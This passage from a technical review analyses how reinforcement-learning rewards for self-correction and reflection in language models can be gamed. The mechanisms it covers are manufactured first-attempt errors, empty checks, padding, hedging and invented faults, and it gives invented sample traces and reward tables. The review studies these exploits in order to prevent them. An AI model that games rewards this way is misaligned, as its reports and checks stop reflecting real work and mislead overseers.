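| STaR (fine-tuning on the model's own successful reasoning) | 53.2 | 49.7 |
| GRPO | 57.0 | 55.8 |
| SCoRe | 51.8 | 54.3 |
| AdaPO | 57.6 | 60.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which has no correction bonus, lowered the accuracy of first answers slightly more than SCoRe did. The drop under SCoRe therefore isn't enough to show that the bonus caused it.

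The results differ by benchmark. On WeMath, SCoRe scored 60.4% on the first answer and 68.0% on the second, close to the 68.8% that the GRPO model reached immediately. Manufactured errors would produce roughly this pattern, since the model would eventually give answers it could have given at the start. On MMMU, SCoRe scored 39.4% and then 45.3%, while the untrained model's first answers were right 54.3% of the time. The second answers recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, which looks more like general damage from training. Wang and colleagues describe the result only as a loss of accuracy in direct answers.

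Abbasloo and Cheng found a smaller gap, and on only one of two models. The figures are first-answer accuracy percentages, averaged over nine benchmarks. For SCoRe on Gemma, the standard deviation across three training runs was 3.7 points.

| Model | Untrained | SCoRe | Other trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 55.3 | 54.1–55.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 27.0 | 32.9 | 36.9–37.1 |

They don't describe the Gemma gap as manufactured error, and there are good reasons to be cautious about doing so. Given the variation across the three runs, the four-point gap is just under two standard errors from zero. SCoRe also keeps first attempts close to the untrained model's throughout Stage I, which took up 50 of the 100 training steps on Gemma, while the other methods could improve their first answers from the beginning. This would leave SCoRe's first answers better than the untrained model's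 but worse than the other methods', which is what happened. The effect of this restriction would be harder to see on Qwen3-8B, where even the best method improved first answers by only 2.3 points.

Formatting may also explain part of the gap. During SCoRe training on Gemma, between 4.8% and 5.4% of first attempts were unreadable, and an unreadable answer scores zero. If the same share were unreadable in testing, and 37% of those answers would otherwise have been right, unreadable answers would lower the score by about two points, or half the gap.

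The unreadable answers could, however, be manufactured errors. They are the easiest mistakes to repair, since the model only has to restate the same answer in the required form. Whether training would reinforce them depends on how the trainer assigned credit. Abbasloo and Cheng write that rewards were "per turn, with no discounting across turns", which can be read in two ways. If each attempt was credited only with its own reward, the margin was +1 and an unreadable first answer earned nothing. If the first attempt was also credited with the later reward at full value, the margin was −9. Qwen3-8B had the same bonus and more training but showed no gap, which is some evidence against the second reading.

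The share of wrong-to-right revisions during Stage II would help show whether the policy was manufacturing errors. If it was, this share should have grown while first-attempt accuracy stalled or fell. Abbasloo and Cheng instead report how their SCoRe models responded to opposing arguments, a situation SCoRe doesn't train for.

### Predicted: degraded code and false alarms

Cho and colleagues' concern that models will deliberately degrade programs is still only a prediction based on the form of the reward. *PAG* (2025) extends the prediction to a model's verdicts on its own work. Its method trains one model to solve problems and judge its solutions, revising a solution only after judging it wrong. If the reward for later answers also counts toward the verdict, training can reinforce a mistaken verdict. For example, a model might solve a problem correctly, judge the solution wrong, and then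 give the same answer again. The mistaken verdict would be rewarded because the final answer is right. *PAG* prevents this by training each turn on its own reward. First-answer accuracy would not reveal this kind of mistake, because it occurs in the verdict.

### Practice with mistakes need not breed them

A model can learn to correct errors without being rewarded for it, so the effect of seeing mistakes in training can be separated from the effect of rewarding corrections. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on computer-generated school mathematics problems. They inserted wrong steps into some of the training solutions, each followed immediately by a marker that withdrew it. Each wrong step began to calculate a quantity before the numbers it depended on were known.

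The retry rate p is the chance of inserting a wrong step at each point in the solution. After one wrong step, another can follow with the same probability, so the average number of wrong steps per correct step is p/(1 − p). At p = 0.2 there is one wrong step for every four correct ones, and at p = 0.5 there are as many wrong steps as correct ones. Ye and colleagues kept the total amount of training text constant, so models trained with more mistakes saw fewer problems.

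Accuracy still rose. On the hardest problems in one test set, a model trained on flawless solutions scored 78%, while a model trained at p = 0.5 scored 94%. When Ye and colleagues instead had the first model retry a step whenever a highly accurate error detector found a mistake, its score rose only to 80%.

At p = 0.2, the trained model withdrew fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, even on long problems. Its training data contained many mistakes, but it made them far less often. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that correct steps still made up 80% of the examples at each point, so a model that favours the most probable continuation will usually write a correct one. The mistakes were also spread over many different wrong steps, which made each one unlikely.

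The result is less reassuring at p = 0.5, where the model withdrew between two and four steps per problem. The model trained on flawless solutions couldn't withdraw a step, yet it solved most of the hardest problems, so it must usually have chosen correctly at every point. Wrong starts therefore probably became more common at p = 0.5, even though final accuracy improved. The extra mistakes came from imitation, since no reward was involved. Ye and colleagues reduced these mistakes by masking the wrong steps, so that the model saw those steps in training but did not learn to predict them. Masking barely changed accuracy, which averaged 97.5% without it and 97.7% with it.

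Training a model to imitate its data also doesn't reward it for making mistakes more often than the data does. With a negative first-attempt margin, however, reinforcement learning can keep raising the error rate for as long as wrong first attempts earn more reward than right ones. The experiments by Ye and colleagues therefore don't contradict the chart-to-code result, in which a bonus of only 0.1 ruined the first attempts.

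The same reasoning applies to safety training on responses that begin harmfully and then stop and reflect. Whether such training makes harmful openings more common should depend on what share of the examples begin that way and whether training masks the openings. This is an inference from mathematics problems. A harmful opening may also do damage even if the model withdraws it a sentence later.

Ye and colleagues had much less success teaching correction by example when they added the retry examples after the model had already trained on flawless solutions. The model did not learn to correct its errors with LoRA, a common method that adjusts a small number of added weights, and some settings left it less accurate than before. Updating all the weights worked, but it required about as much computation as training on the retry examples from the start.

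The examples are easy to produce. Ye and colleagues took correct solutions, inserted a later step too early, then retracted it and continued with the right one. Training on these artificial mistakes worked nearly as well as training on carefully constructed ones. The model could therefore practise correcting errors that a program had inserted, without being rewarded for its own errors.

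## How do empty checks, hedging and padding earn reward?

A manufactured error earns nothing unless the model also repairs it. Empty checks and padding avoid the risk of a failed repair, because a model can add them to an answer that is already right. Whether they earn reward depends on what the scorer counts.

### Presence, repetition and tentative wording

Suppose a right answer earns 1, and a passage between reflection tags earns another 0.25 whatever it contains. This invented trace then scores 1.25:

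> 17 × 6 = 102. (Reflection:) Let me verify this carefully. Each step is consistent with the one before. The answer is confirmed: 102.

In a GRPO group of eight right answers, where four include an empty reflection that earns a 0.25 bonus, the mean reward is 1.125 and the standard deviation is 0.125. The traces with a reflection therefore get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If only the answer were rewarded, all eight would get an advantage of zero. The bonus makes reflection universal, but once every trace in a group contains a reflection, it cancels out and has no further influence on what the reflections contain. A genuine check would earn the same 0.25, so training reinforces whichever kind of reflection the policy already writes.

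If the scorer instead pays 0.1 for each step that begins with a word such as "wait", repetition earns more:

> 17 × 6 = 102. Wait, 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so 102. Wait, 60 and 42 do make 102. Wait, so the answer is 102.

This trace earns 1.3. Without a cap, a wrong answer followed by eleven such steps would earn 1.1, more than a right answer with none.

Hedging can pay when a judge scores individual claims. Suppose a right claim earns +1 and a firm wrong claim −1, but a tentative wrong claim passes with 0. Compare two versions of the same mistake:

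> 17 × 6 = 92. No, 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so 102.

> 17 × 6 might be 92. Perhaps not: 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so 102.

Counting only the two proposed products, the firm version scores 0 and the hedged version scores 1.

Suppose a judge gives 1 point for a firm claim that is right, −1 for a firm claim that is wrong, h for a tentative claim that is right, and 0 for a tentative claim that is wrong. If a claim has a chance p of being right, it earns 2p − 1 on average when stated firmly and p·h when hedged, so hedging earns more when p is below 1/(2 − h). With h = 0.5, the threshold is 67%, so a hedge is still a sign that the model is unsure. With h = 1, hedging earns more at any confidence short of certainty, so hedges no longer indicate how sure the model is. This judge is hypothetical, and the training runs described below tracked accuracy, writing quality and reflection, but not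 hedging.

### SRPO: tags, effects and a target length

SRPO, whose first-attempt margin is positive, combines a payment for presence with payments for effect and length. Wan and colleagues define the total reward as

R = 0.5·F + 0.5·r1 + 0.25·T + E + 0.1·f(L)

F is 1 if the reasoning has the required tags, and T is 1 if the reflection has them. As before, r1 is 1 if the first solution is correct. E depends on how the reflection changes the answer, and f(L) depends on the length of the whole response.

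| Outcome | Effect payment E | Total with all tags, before the length term |
|---|---|---|
| right→right | +0.25 | 1.50 |
| wrong→right | +0.50 | 1.25 |
| right→wrong | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| wrong→wrong | 0 | 0.75 |

In all four cases, E equals 0.5·r2 − 0.25·r1, so the text of the reflection does not affect it. An empty check on a right answer earns 0.25 for the tags and 0.25 for keeping the answer, the same as a careful check. On a wrong answer, an empty check earns only the 0.25 for the tags, while a successful repair earns 0.75. The effect reward therefore favours real checking only when it corrects a mistake. It also discourages reflections that spoil a right answer, which earn 0.5 less than those that keep it.

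The length term is

f(L) = exp(−2·|L − target| / (maximum − target))

Wan and colleagues set the target response length at twice the length of the first solution and the maximum at 2.5 times. A response at the target earns the full 0.1, and one at 1.5 or 2.5 times the first solution's length earns about 0.014. This discourages padding beyond the target but rewards padding up to it. If the first solution takes 400 tokens, and the reflection and second solution together take 200, adding 200 tokens of filler raises the reward by almost 0.09.

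If all eight traces in a GRPO group are right→right and correctly tagged, their rewards differ only through the small length term, which becomes the whole training signal. Wan and colleagues kept only training samples with accuracy scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which should make such groups uncommon at first. The trained model wrote longer responses than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. The length target would produce this result, though Wan and colleagues take it as a sign of effective reflection training.

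The training prompt includes a format example that shows how little a reflection needs to do to earn reward. The example adds 1 and 1 to get 2, calls this correct but too brief, then explains the sum in more detail and gets 2 again. It would earn 1.5 before the length term. The policy had also seen more useful reflections. Wan and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples, and in roughly 70% of them the reflection criticised a wrong initial solution.

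They tested the parts of the method by leaving them out. The figures are average scores over five benchmarks that combine images and text:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4 |
| GRPO | 49.8 |
| GRPO with two rounds of thinking and no reflection | 50.3 |
| SRPO | 53.5 |
| SRPO without the length term | 53.1 |
| SRPO without the effect payments | 52.0 |
| SRPO without the fine-tuning on reflections | 51.2 |
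| Fine-tuning on reflections alone | 46.6 |

The run without effect rewards comes closest to rewarding reflections just for being present. By the printed formula, it rewarded the first solution, the tags and the length, but not the final answer, so an empty check would have earned as much as a real one. Average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but this doesn't show that the reflections stayed useful, because an empty check leaves right answers unchanged and hardly lowers accuracy. Wan and colleagues argue that their reward discourages empty and verbose reflections, but they compare only accuracy and don't count such reflections. They also report no run without the tag reward, which directly rewards the presence of a reflection.

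### OPERA: counting the steps that seem to help

A scorer can also ask whether each reflective step made a good answer more likely. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, do this for creative writing, where there is no single right answer to check against. They measure how probable the model considers a reference text, given its reasoning so far. A step counts as productive if it contains a keyword such as "wait" or "but" and raises that probability. With n productive steps, the reflection reward is

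tanh(n/2)

The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off towards 1. Another reward ranks the complete response against the others in its group by how probable it makes the reference text. The total reward weights the reflection reward at 0.7 and the rank reward at 0.3.

After weighting, the first productive step earns 0.32, the second 0.21, the third 0.10 and the fourth 0.04. All later steps together add less than 0.03. This limits endless repetition, though three or four repetitions still earn most of the available reward.

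Steps that lower the probability of the reference text cost nothing in the reflection reward. They can reduce the total only by lowering the response's rank, which is worth at most 0.3. The table applies the formula to four possible responses:

| Response | Reflection | Rank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No keyword, best in the group | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One productive step, worst in the group | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
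| One productive step, best in the group | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Three productive steps and three harmful ones, worst in the group | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |

A single productive step adds more to the reward than moving from last place to first. With these weights, a model that fills its reasoning with babble can gain more from a few lucky steps than it loses through the rank, which Jiang and colleagues expect to penalise babble. The formula counts a tiny rise in probability as much as a large one, so a keyword step with a random effect counts as productive about half the time. Six such steps would earn about 0.59 on average. Jiang and colleagues chose to count rises because this prevents one extreme jump from dominating the reward.

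They also trained Qwen3-8B with each reward alone. Higher scores are better:

| Training | HelloBench-C | HelloBench-G | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.7 | 42.0 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| Both rewards | 38.9 | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| Reflection reward only | 33.7 | 46.6 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| Rank reward only | 38.9 | 41.6 | 71.3 | 77.2 |

With the reflection reward alone, two of the four scores fell below those of the model before reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the process risks "superficial overthinking". That is plausible, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how many of the added reflections were superficial. On Creative Writing V3, the standard deviation for this model was 3.5 points, about the size of the fall from 71.9. The full method trained for only 26 steps, so an exploit that develops slowly might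 not have had time to appear.

### Inventing faults in correct work

A model that needs an error to report can also invent one. This is a false alarm, the opposite fault to approving a mistake without checking it:

> 17 × 6 = 102. Wait, I forgot to carry the 4. Doing it properly, 60 and 42 make 102. The answer is 102.

The first product was correct. If the scorer gives 0.25 for each error the model reports and fixes, the trace earns 1.25, and checking the final answer can't show that the model made up the error.

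*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a proof checker could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while listing faults that didn't exist. The checker is a language model that lists the faults in a mathematical proof and then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. In the first version of the training, the checker's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and an expert's, so the right score earned the full reward whether or not the listed faults were real.

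To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained another model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the checker's analyses. It rates whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the checker's reward by this rating, so a correct score supported by invented faults earns little or nothing. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, training had rewarded the checker for high ratings from that same model, so some of the gain may reflect flaws that the meta-verifier misses.

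Shao and colleagues used the same idea to train a model to assess its own proofs. When they had asked an earlier version to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. The new reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the quality of the proof and 0.24 to the self-assessment. The self-assessment part is the accuracy of the model's score for its own proof, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating. The formula gives these rewards:

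| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete, well justified | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fundamentally flawed (false alarm) | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors, correctly described | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Complete | at most 0.50 |
| Fundamentally flawed | Fundamentally flawed, correctly described | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | Complete | 0 |

Admitting a real fault always earns more than hiding it, and inventing one loses reward. Planting a fault in order to report it also lowers the reward, since even a minor error reduces the best possible reward from 1 to 0.62. Hedging on the score gains nothing when the proof is either complete or fundamentally flawed, because a self-assessment of 0.5 gets half credit in both cases, and a firm score for the more likely case gets at least as much on average. All of this depends on the checker and the meta-verifier being right.

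The trained model's self-assessments did reflect the quality of its proofs. Shao and colleagues had the model attempt each of 31 difficult competition problems 32 times, then picked the proof it had scored highest for each problem. The separate checker rated these proofs well above the average attempt. Mathematical experts also examined the model's best proofs from three competitions and found that, on problems it had not fully solved, it had typically identified the real faults in its own proofs.

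Other designs judge reflections inside an ordinary reasoning trace. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, call theirs RLERR. A strong language model, such as GPT-4o, reads the whole trace and gives its reflections a score from 0 to 10 using five principles:

- Truthfulness: the reflection doesn't invent errors in correct steps or approve wrong ones.
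- Constructiveness: it proposes a correction or a next step as well as a complaint.
- Specificity: it identifies the exact place or nature of the error.
- Substantiveness: it does real verification, such as deriving a formula again.
- Information gain: it opens a new path or breaks a loop, and doesn't repeat what the trace already contains.

Truthfulness takes priority, so a reflection that raises a false alarm or blindly approves an answer scores at most 2, however long it is. Superficial reflections score 3 to 5, and successful corrections score 6 to 8. Scores of 9 and 10 are for deeper contributions, such as checking an answer by a different method.

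These bands address several of the exploits. The judge should give the false alarm above at most 2 and vague doubt at most 5. But the rubric doesn't specify a score for a routine check that correctly finds nothing wrong. A repaired mistake gets at least 6, so it might outscore a right answer followed by a brief check, and both would earn the same reward for the final answer. A right answer can score even higher if the model verifies it by another method, even for a calculation as simple as 17 × 6, where the extra work is padding. These consequences follow from the rubric's wording, and the experiments don't test them.

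RLERR combines the judge's score with a reward for right answers. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on its own accurate critiques, which raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 58.5% to 61.7%. RLERR then raised it to 65.1%. The same two steps took a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 47.2% to 47.3% and then to 50.7%. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the smaller model's accuracy stalled at 42–44% with either reward alone and peaked near 49% with both.

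Wang and colleagues also measured false alarms indirectly, by having the 7-billion-parameter models critique and correct another model's 30 answers to the AIME problems, seven of which were right. The untrained critic corrected one wrong answer and made two right ones wrong. After RLERR, the critic corrected nine and made one right answer wrong. That is a large gain in corrections, but the drop from two spoiled answers to one is too small to show that false alarms fell. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the training may make a model too cautious and sometimes lead it to try to correct valid steps.

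The paper measures effective reflection with the Effective Reflection Ratio, the share of reflection keywords that appear in responses with right answers. The ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.54 on the larger model, but this doesn't show whether the added checks do anything. An empty check after a right answer raises the ratio, and a model can also raise it by solving more problems without reflecting any better.

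### How often reflection changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what happens after a reasoning model first reaches an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked each point where a trace reached a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample. Kang and colleagues then compared each candidate with the next one.

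More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and corrections from wrong to right usually made up less than 2%. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Under SRPO's effect rewards, a gain of that size would be worth 0.007 to 0.018 per trace, compared with a reward of 0.25 for tags and as much as 0.1 from the length term.

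A good check of a right answer should confirm it, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the check was empty. It is more suspicious that the models reflected more on easy problems, where there was less to correct, than on hard ones. Much of that extra reflection was probably padding, even if the checks could have found errors.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, come closer to testing whether a reasoning step is empty. They slightly change the numbers in the step, stop the model there, and measure how much its confidence in its original final answer shifts. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in those steps too. The step's score is the average size of the two shifts. For example, if confidence goes from 0.90 to 0.88 with the earlier steps intact and from 0.30 to 0.26 with errors in them, the score is 0.03.

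Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has almost no influence on the answer, which they define as a score of 0.005 or less. On the MATH dataset, decorative steps made up about 35% of all steps in Kimi-K2.6, nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification.

A check that contains real arithmetic can still be empty in practice if the model doesn't use the result, so reading a check isn't enough to tell whether it works. In one example, after Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the earlier steps, the trace still contained a correct verification that could have corrected the answer. The model didn't use it and answered wrongly. In other cases, a model followed the verification and recovered. The researchers could also adjust a model's internal activations to make it use a step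 it would otherwise not have used.

Models also sometimes claim to fix an error without doing so. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to tell it that it had made a mistake early on. They called the response a "fake correction" if the model edited the text but kept the same faulty logic. Reasoning models often work through a problem several times in one trace, so the table separates the first solution from later ones. The share of true corrections in later solutions follows by subtraction.

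| Response to the prompt | First solution | Later solutions |
|---|---|---|
| True correction | 67.1% | 4.7% |
| Fake correction | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| Refusal to correct | 0.5% | 31.1% |

The test inserted prompts telling the model it had made an error, so the rate of fake corrections could be different in ordinary use. By the later solutions, the model had also built more of its reasoning on the early mistake, which may make a true correction harder. The model's own reflections became 62.5% less frequent from the first solution in a trace to the last, and more of them broke off before finishing the check.

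Jiang, Dong and colleagues are more pessimistic about later reasoning than Kang and colleagues, who found that reflection raised accuracy in all eight of their models. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, excluding cases where both solutions were right, Jiang, Dong and colleagues found that later solutions went from right to wrong in 15.5% of cases and from wrong to right in only 5.4%. The papers may disagree because Kang and colleagues used the model's final answer, while Jiang, Dong and colleagues used the later solutions themselves, and a model need not adopt the last solution it writes.

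### Emptiness without a reflection reward

Kang and colleagues studied four models trained by reinforcement learning and four trained to imitate the reasoning of other models. They don't mention a separate reward for reflection in any of them, and neither Zhao and colleagues nor Jiang, Dong and colleagues mention one for the models they studied. Models can evidently produce a lot of reflection that changes nothing even without such a reward.

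Empty checks, hedging and padding survive training when the reward depends only on the final answer. Training reinforces an empty check when the answer is right and discourages it when the answer is wrong. Since the check doesn't affect the answer, these effects cancel out on average, and the habit becomes neither more nor less common unless the developer also penalizes length. If the developer also rewards tags or keywords, responses that contain them score higher, so training spreads the habit.

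The published experiments don't show how much a reflection reward increases empty reflection. The tests of SRPO and OPERA change the reward but measure accuracy or writing quality, while Kang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues examine the reflections without changing the reward. Training the same model with and without SRPO's tag reward, then scoring both versions' reflections by Zhao and colleagues' method, would measure the difference.

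Imitation can also spread reflection that changes nothing, and Kang and colleagues found that such text is useful as training material. They took traces that reached the right answer more than six times and cut them off at different points, from the first time the answer appeared to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on these traces, using the same total number of tokens each time. Traces cut at the sixth answer produced models that were 4.05 points more accurate than traces cut at the first, even though the longer traces covered only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later reflection for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces show the model more ways of solving each problem.

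Removing such text from training data may therefore reduce accuracy, depending on what the model can already do. When Zhao and colleagues removed the least influential half of the steps and trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own shortened traces, its average reasoning on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. That model could already reason at length, whereas Kang and colleagues were teaching long reasoning to models that had not yet learned it.

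## Does crediting only net improvement remove the incentive?

Net improvement is the quality of the final answer minus the quality at a stated starting point. Rewarding it gives the model no reason to manufacture errors if a developer sets the starting point before the model writes anything. But if the starting point is the model's own first attempt, the model has a reason to put errors in that attempt, because a worse first attempt leaves more room to improve.

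### Two starting points

Suppose the revision is always right and the whole trace shares one score. If that score is the improvement over the first attempt, r2 − r1, a right→right trace earns 0 and a wrong→right trace earns 1, so the first-attempt margin is −1. Now suppose the developer estimates in advance that the policy has a 60% chance of solving the problem, and rewards r2 − 0.6 instead. Both traces earn 0.4, so the margin is zero. It would be zero with any other estimate too, because changing the estimate changes both rewards by the same amount.

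GRPO already works this way when only the final answer earns reward. It subtracts the same group mean from every output's reward, so an output gains nothing by starting badly.

A developer can also measure improvement within a single trace by estimating the chance of success after each step. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.6 in two invented traces for the same problem. In the first, the model manufactures an error, which lowers the estimate to 0.1, and then repairs it, which raises the estimate to 0.9. In the second, the model takes the right step immediately and the estimate goes straight to 0.9.

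| What the reward counts | Error, then repair (0.6, 0.1, 0.9) | Right at once (0.6, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gains only | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gains and losses | −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 | 0.3 |

Counting gains alone gives the trace with the error an extra 0.5, exactly what the error lost. This always happens, because gains minus losses equal the net change:

total gains = last estimate − first estimate + total losses

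Every loss that the model later recovers therefore adds its full size to the reward, and the model can do this repeatedly. If it spoiled and repaired the same step twice (0.6, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9), its gains would total 1.6.

Counting losses at half weight reduces the extra reward for the error from 0.5 to 0.25, and only full weight removes it. A weight above 1 would penalize every setback, including an honest mistake on a hard problem.

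### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent gained reward whenever it rode closer to the goal and lost nothing when it rode further off. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The agent earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the part that led away.

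In a smaller example from the slides, every move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, one move forward and one back earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so going back and forth forever earns more than finishing. If the move back also loses 3, the pair earns −2, the same as without the bonus.

A manufactured error followed by a repair is the same kind of loop. A length limit on the trace restricts how many loops a language model can make, but even one can earn more reward than a direct solution.

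### Potential-based shaping

The remedy in the slides comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, a reward for each transition and a discount factor γ. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

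F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this addition if and only if it is optimal without it. The potential can be any function of the state and doesn't have to be a good estimate of anything.

The theorem assumes a finite set of states. When γ = 1, Klassen also requires an end state that the agent cannot leave and that gives no further reward, and the agent must be certain to reach it under any policy. A language model with a length limit meets these conditions because its state is the text so far and every trace eventually stops.

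The terms cancel because the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. With γ = 1, and writing Φ0, Φ1, …, ΦT for the potentials along a trace, the extra rewards sum to

(Φ1 − Φ0) + (Φ2 − Φ1) + … + (ΦT − ΦT−1) = ΦT − Φ0

With γ below 1, the sum is γ^T·ΦT − Φ0, where Φ0 is the value of Φ for the bare problem and ΦT is its value at the shared end state. Both values are the same for every trace on that problem, so with γ = 1 the route between the two states doesn't affect the total.

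In the worked example, the last estimate of 0.9 belongs to a particular answer, not to an end state that all answers share. If the last value instead comes from the answer check, as 1 or 0, the gains and losses sum to the final-answer reward minus 0.6. Adding this sum to the ordinary reward doubles the weight on the final answer and shifts every total by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also consider this kind of rescaling safe, because it doesn't change how policies rank.

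The proof concerns the value of each action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in state s by Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The same shift applies under any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping reward is also nearly optimal without it. When a model begins its first attempt, the state contains only the problem, so shaping lowers the value of a right start and a wrong start equally and leaves the first-attempt margin the same as under the original reward.

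Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of addition may make a worse policy optimal without further assumptions about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the conditions for this converse, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies. The converse concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so a reward can depart from the formula without encouraging errors. For example, SRPO departs from it by rewarding the effect of a reflection, yet its first-attempt margin is positive.

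### The term missing from SCoRe's bonus

SCoRe's bonus, α(r2 − r1), has the form of a shaping reward whose potential is α times the correctness of the current answer. But it covers only the step from the first attempt to the revision. The complete sum also includes the step from the starting point to the first attempt:

α(r1 − v) + α(r2 − r1) = α(r2 − v)

Here v is a value set before the model writes anything. The first term charges the model for a wrong first attempt, and SCoRe's bonus omits it. Restoring the term and crediting it to the first attempt would raise the margin by α, from 1 − λα to 1 + α(1 − λ). With α = 10, the margins are:

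| Credit share λ | SCoRe's bonus | Bonus with the missing term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +11 |
| 0.1 | 0 | +10 |
| 1 | −9 | +1 |

With full credit sharing, the total margin is +1, the same as with no bonus. With less sharing, the terms don't fully cancel for the first attempt, but the remainder favours getting that attempt right.

Kumar and colleagues avoided the negative margins by training with λ = 0, but in that setting the bonus has less effect than its size suggests. The first attempt is already fixed when the model starts its revision, so a right revision earns 11 more than a wrong one whether that attempt was right or wrong. The bonus raises this difference from 1 to 11, but it doesn't favour changing an answer over keeping it. It can still help learning, since a larger reward counts for more against the KL penalty and the reward for the first attempt. The bonus's limited effect may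 explain why removing it lowered final accuracy by only 1.8 points.

### Why a reward that cancels can't favour correction

Developers add correction bonuses to break the tie in reward between repairing a weak first answer and giving the best answer first. If the loss for a weak first answer fully cancels the gain from repairing it, the bonus adds the same amount to both strategies and the tie remains.

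To break the tie in favour of correction, wrong→right must earn more than right→right. If the first attempt shares that reward in full, the first-attempt margin becomes negative. No formula can avoid this, because rewarding correction more than being right at once means rewarding a wrong start more than a right one. A developer can instead change which attempt gets the credit, as SCoRe does by training the revision without crediting the first attempt.

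The dilemma applies only to problems the policy could have solved on the first attempt. On harder problems, a repaired error earns 1 and an unrepaired one earns 0, so even a plain final-answer reward favours correction.

The tied strategies can also perform differently on new problems. Kumar and colleagues trained one version of their model on single attempts only. It solved 61.8% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt, but only 59.4% after it was told to revise. The full SCoRe model solved 64.4% after revising. Learning to correct therefore gave better final answers than even the single-attempt model's first attempts.

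A reward that cancels may still help the policy learn faster. As Klassen points out, if the potential of each state equals the best total reward obtainable from it, the best total in the shaped problem is zero everywhere. The agent can then tell whether a move was a mistake without waiting until the end. Ng and colleagues tested rougher potentials on a grid where the agent had to walk to the opposite corner and each move succeeded 80% of the time. One was minus the approximate number of moves still needed, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

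Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn the value of each action, potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as starting from different initial values. Shaping therefore gives such a learner a head start without changing its goal.

Whether a language model benefits depends on the trainer. GRPO with one score per trace gives no benefit, because the sum left after cancellation is the same for every trace on a problem, and subtracting the group mean removes it. A trainer that scores steps separately can use the estimates. If it credits each step with all the reward from that point on, and the end state has a potential of zero, a step's credit is the final-answer reward minus the estimate just before the step.

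In the worked example, if the final answer is right, the error gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the same as a right first step. But an estimate of 0.1 after the error implies that nine in ten such traces will fail, and in those the error gets −0.6. The error therefore averages −0.5 and a right first step averages +0.3, which match the changes in the estimate. Training on this credit discourages the error because it usually leads to failure, but this effect fades if the policy becomes reliable at repairing it.

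### CoCoS's accumulated reward

CoCoS tries to find a middle way between a reward that cancels and one that pays only for change. Cho and colleagues call it an accumulated reward. For T attempts, it is

R = γ^(T−1)·r1 + Σ γ^(T−t)·(r_t − r_(t−1)), summed from t = 2 to T

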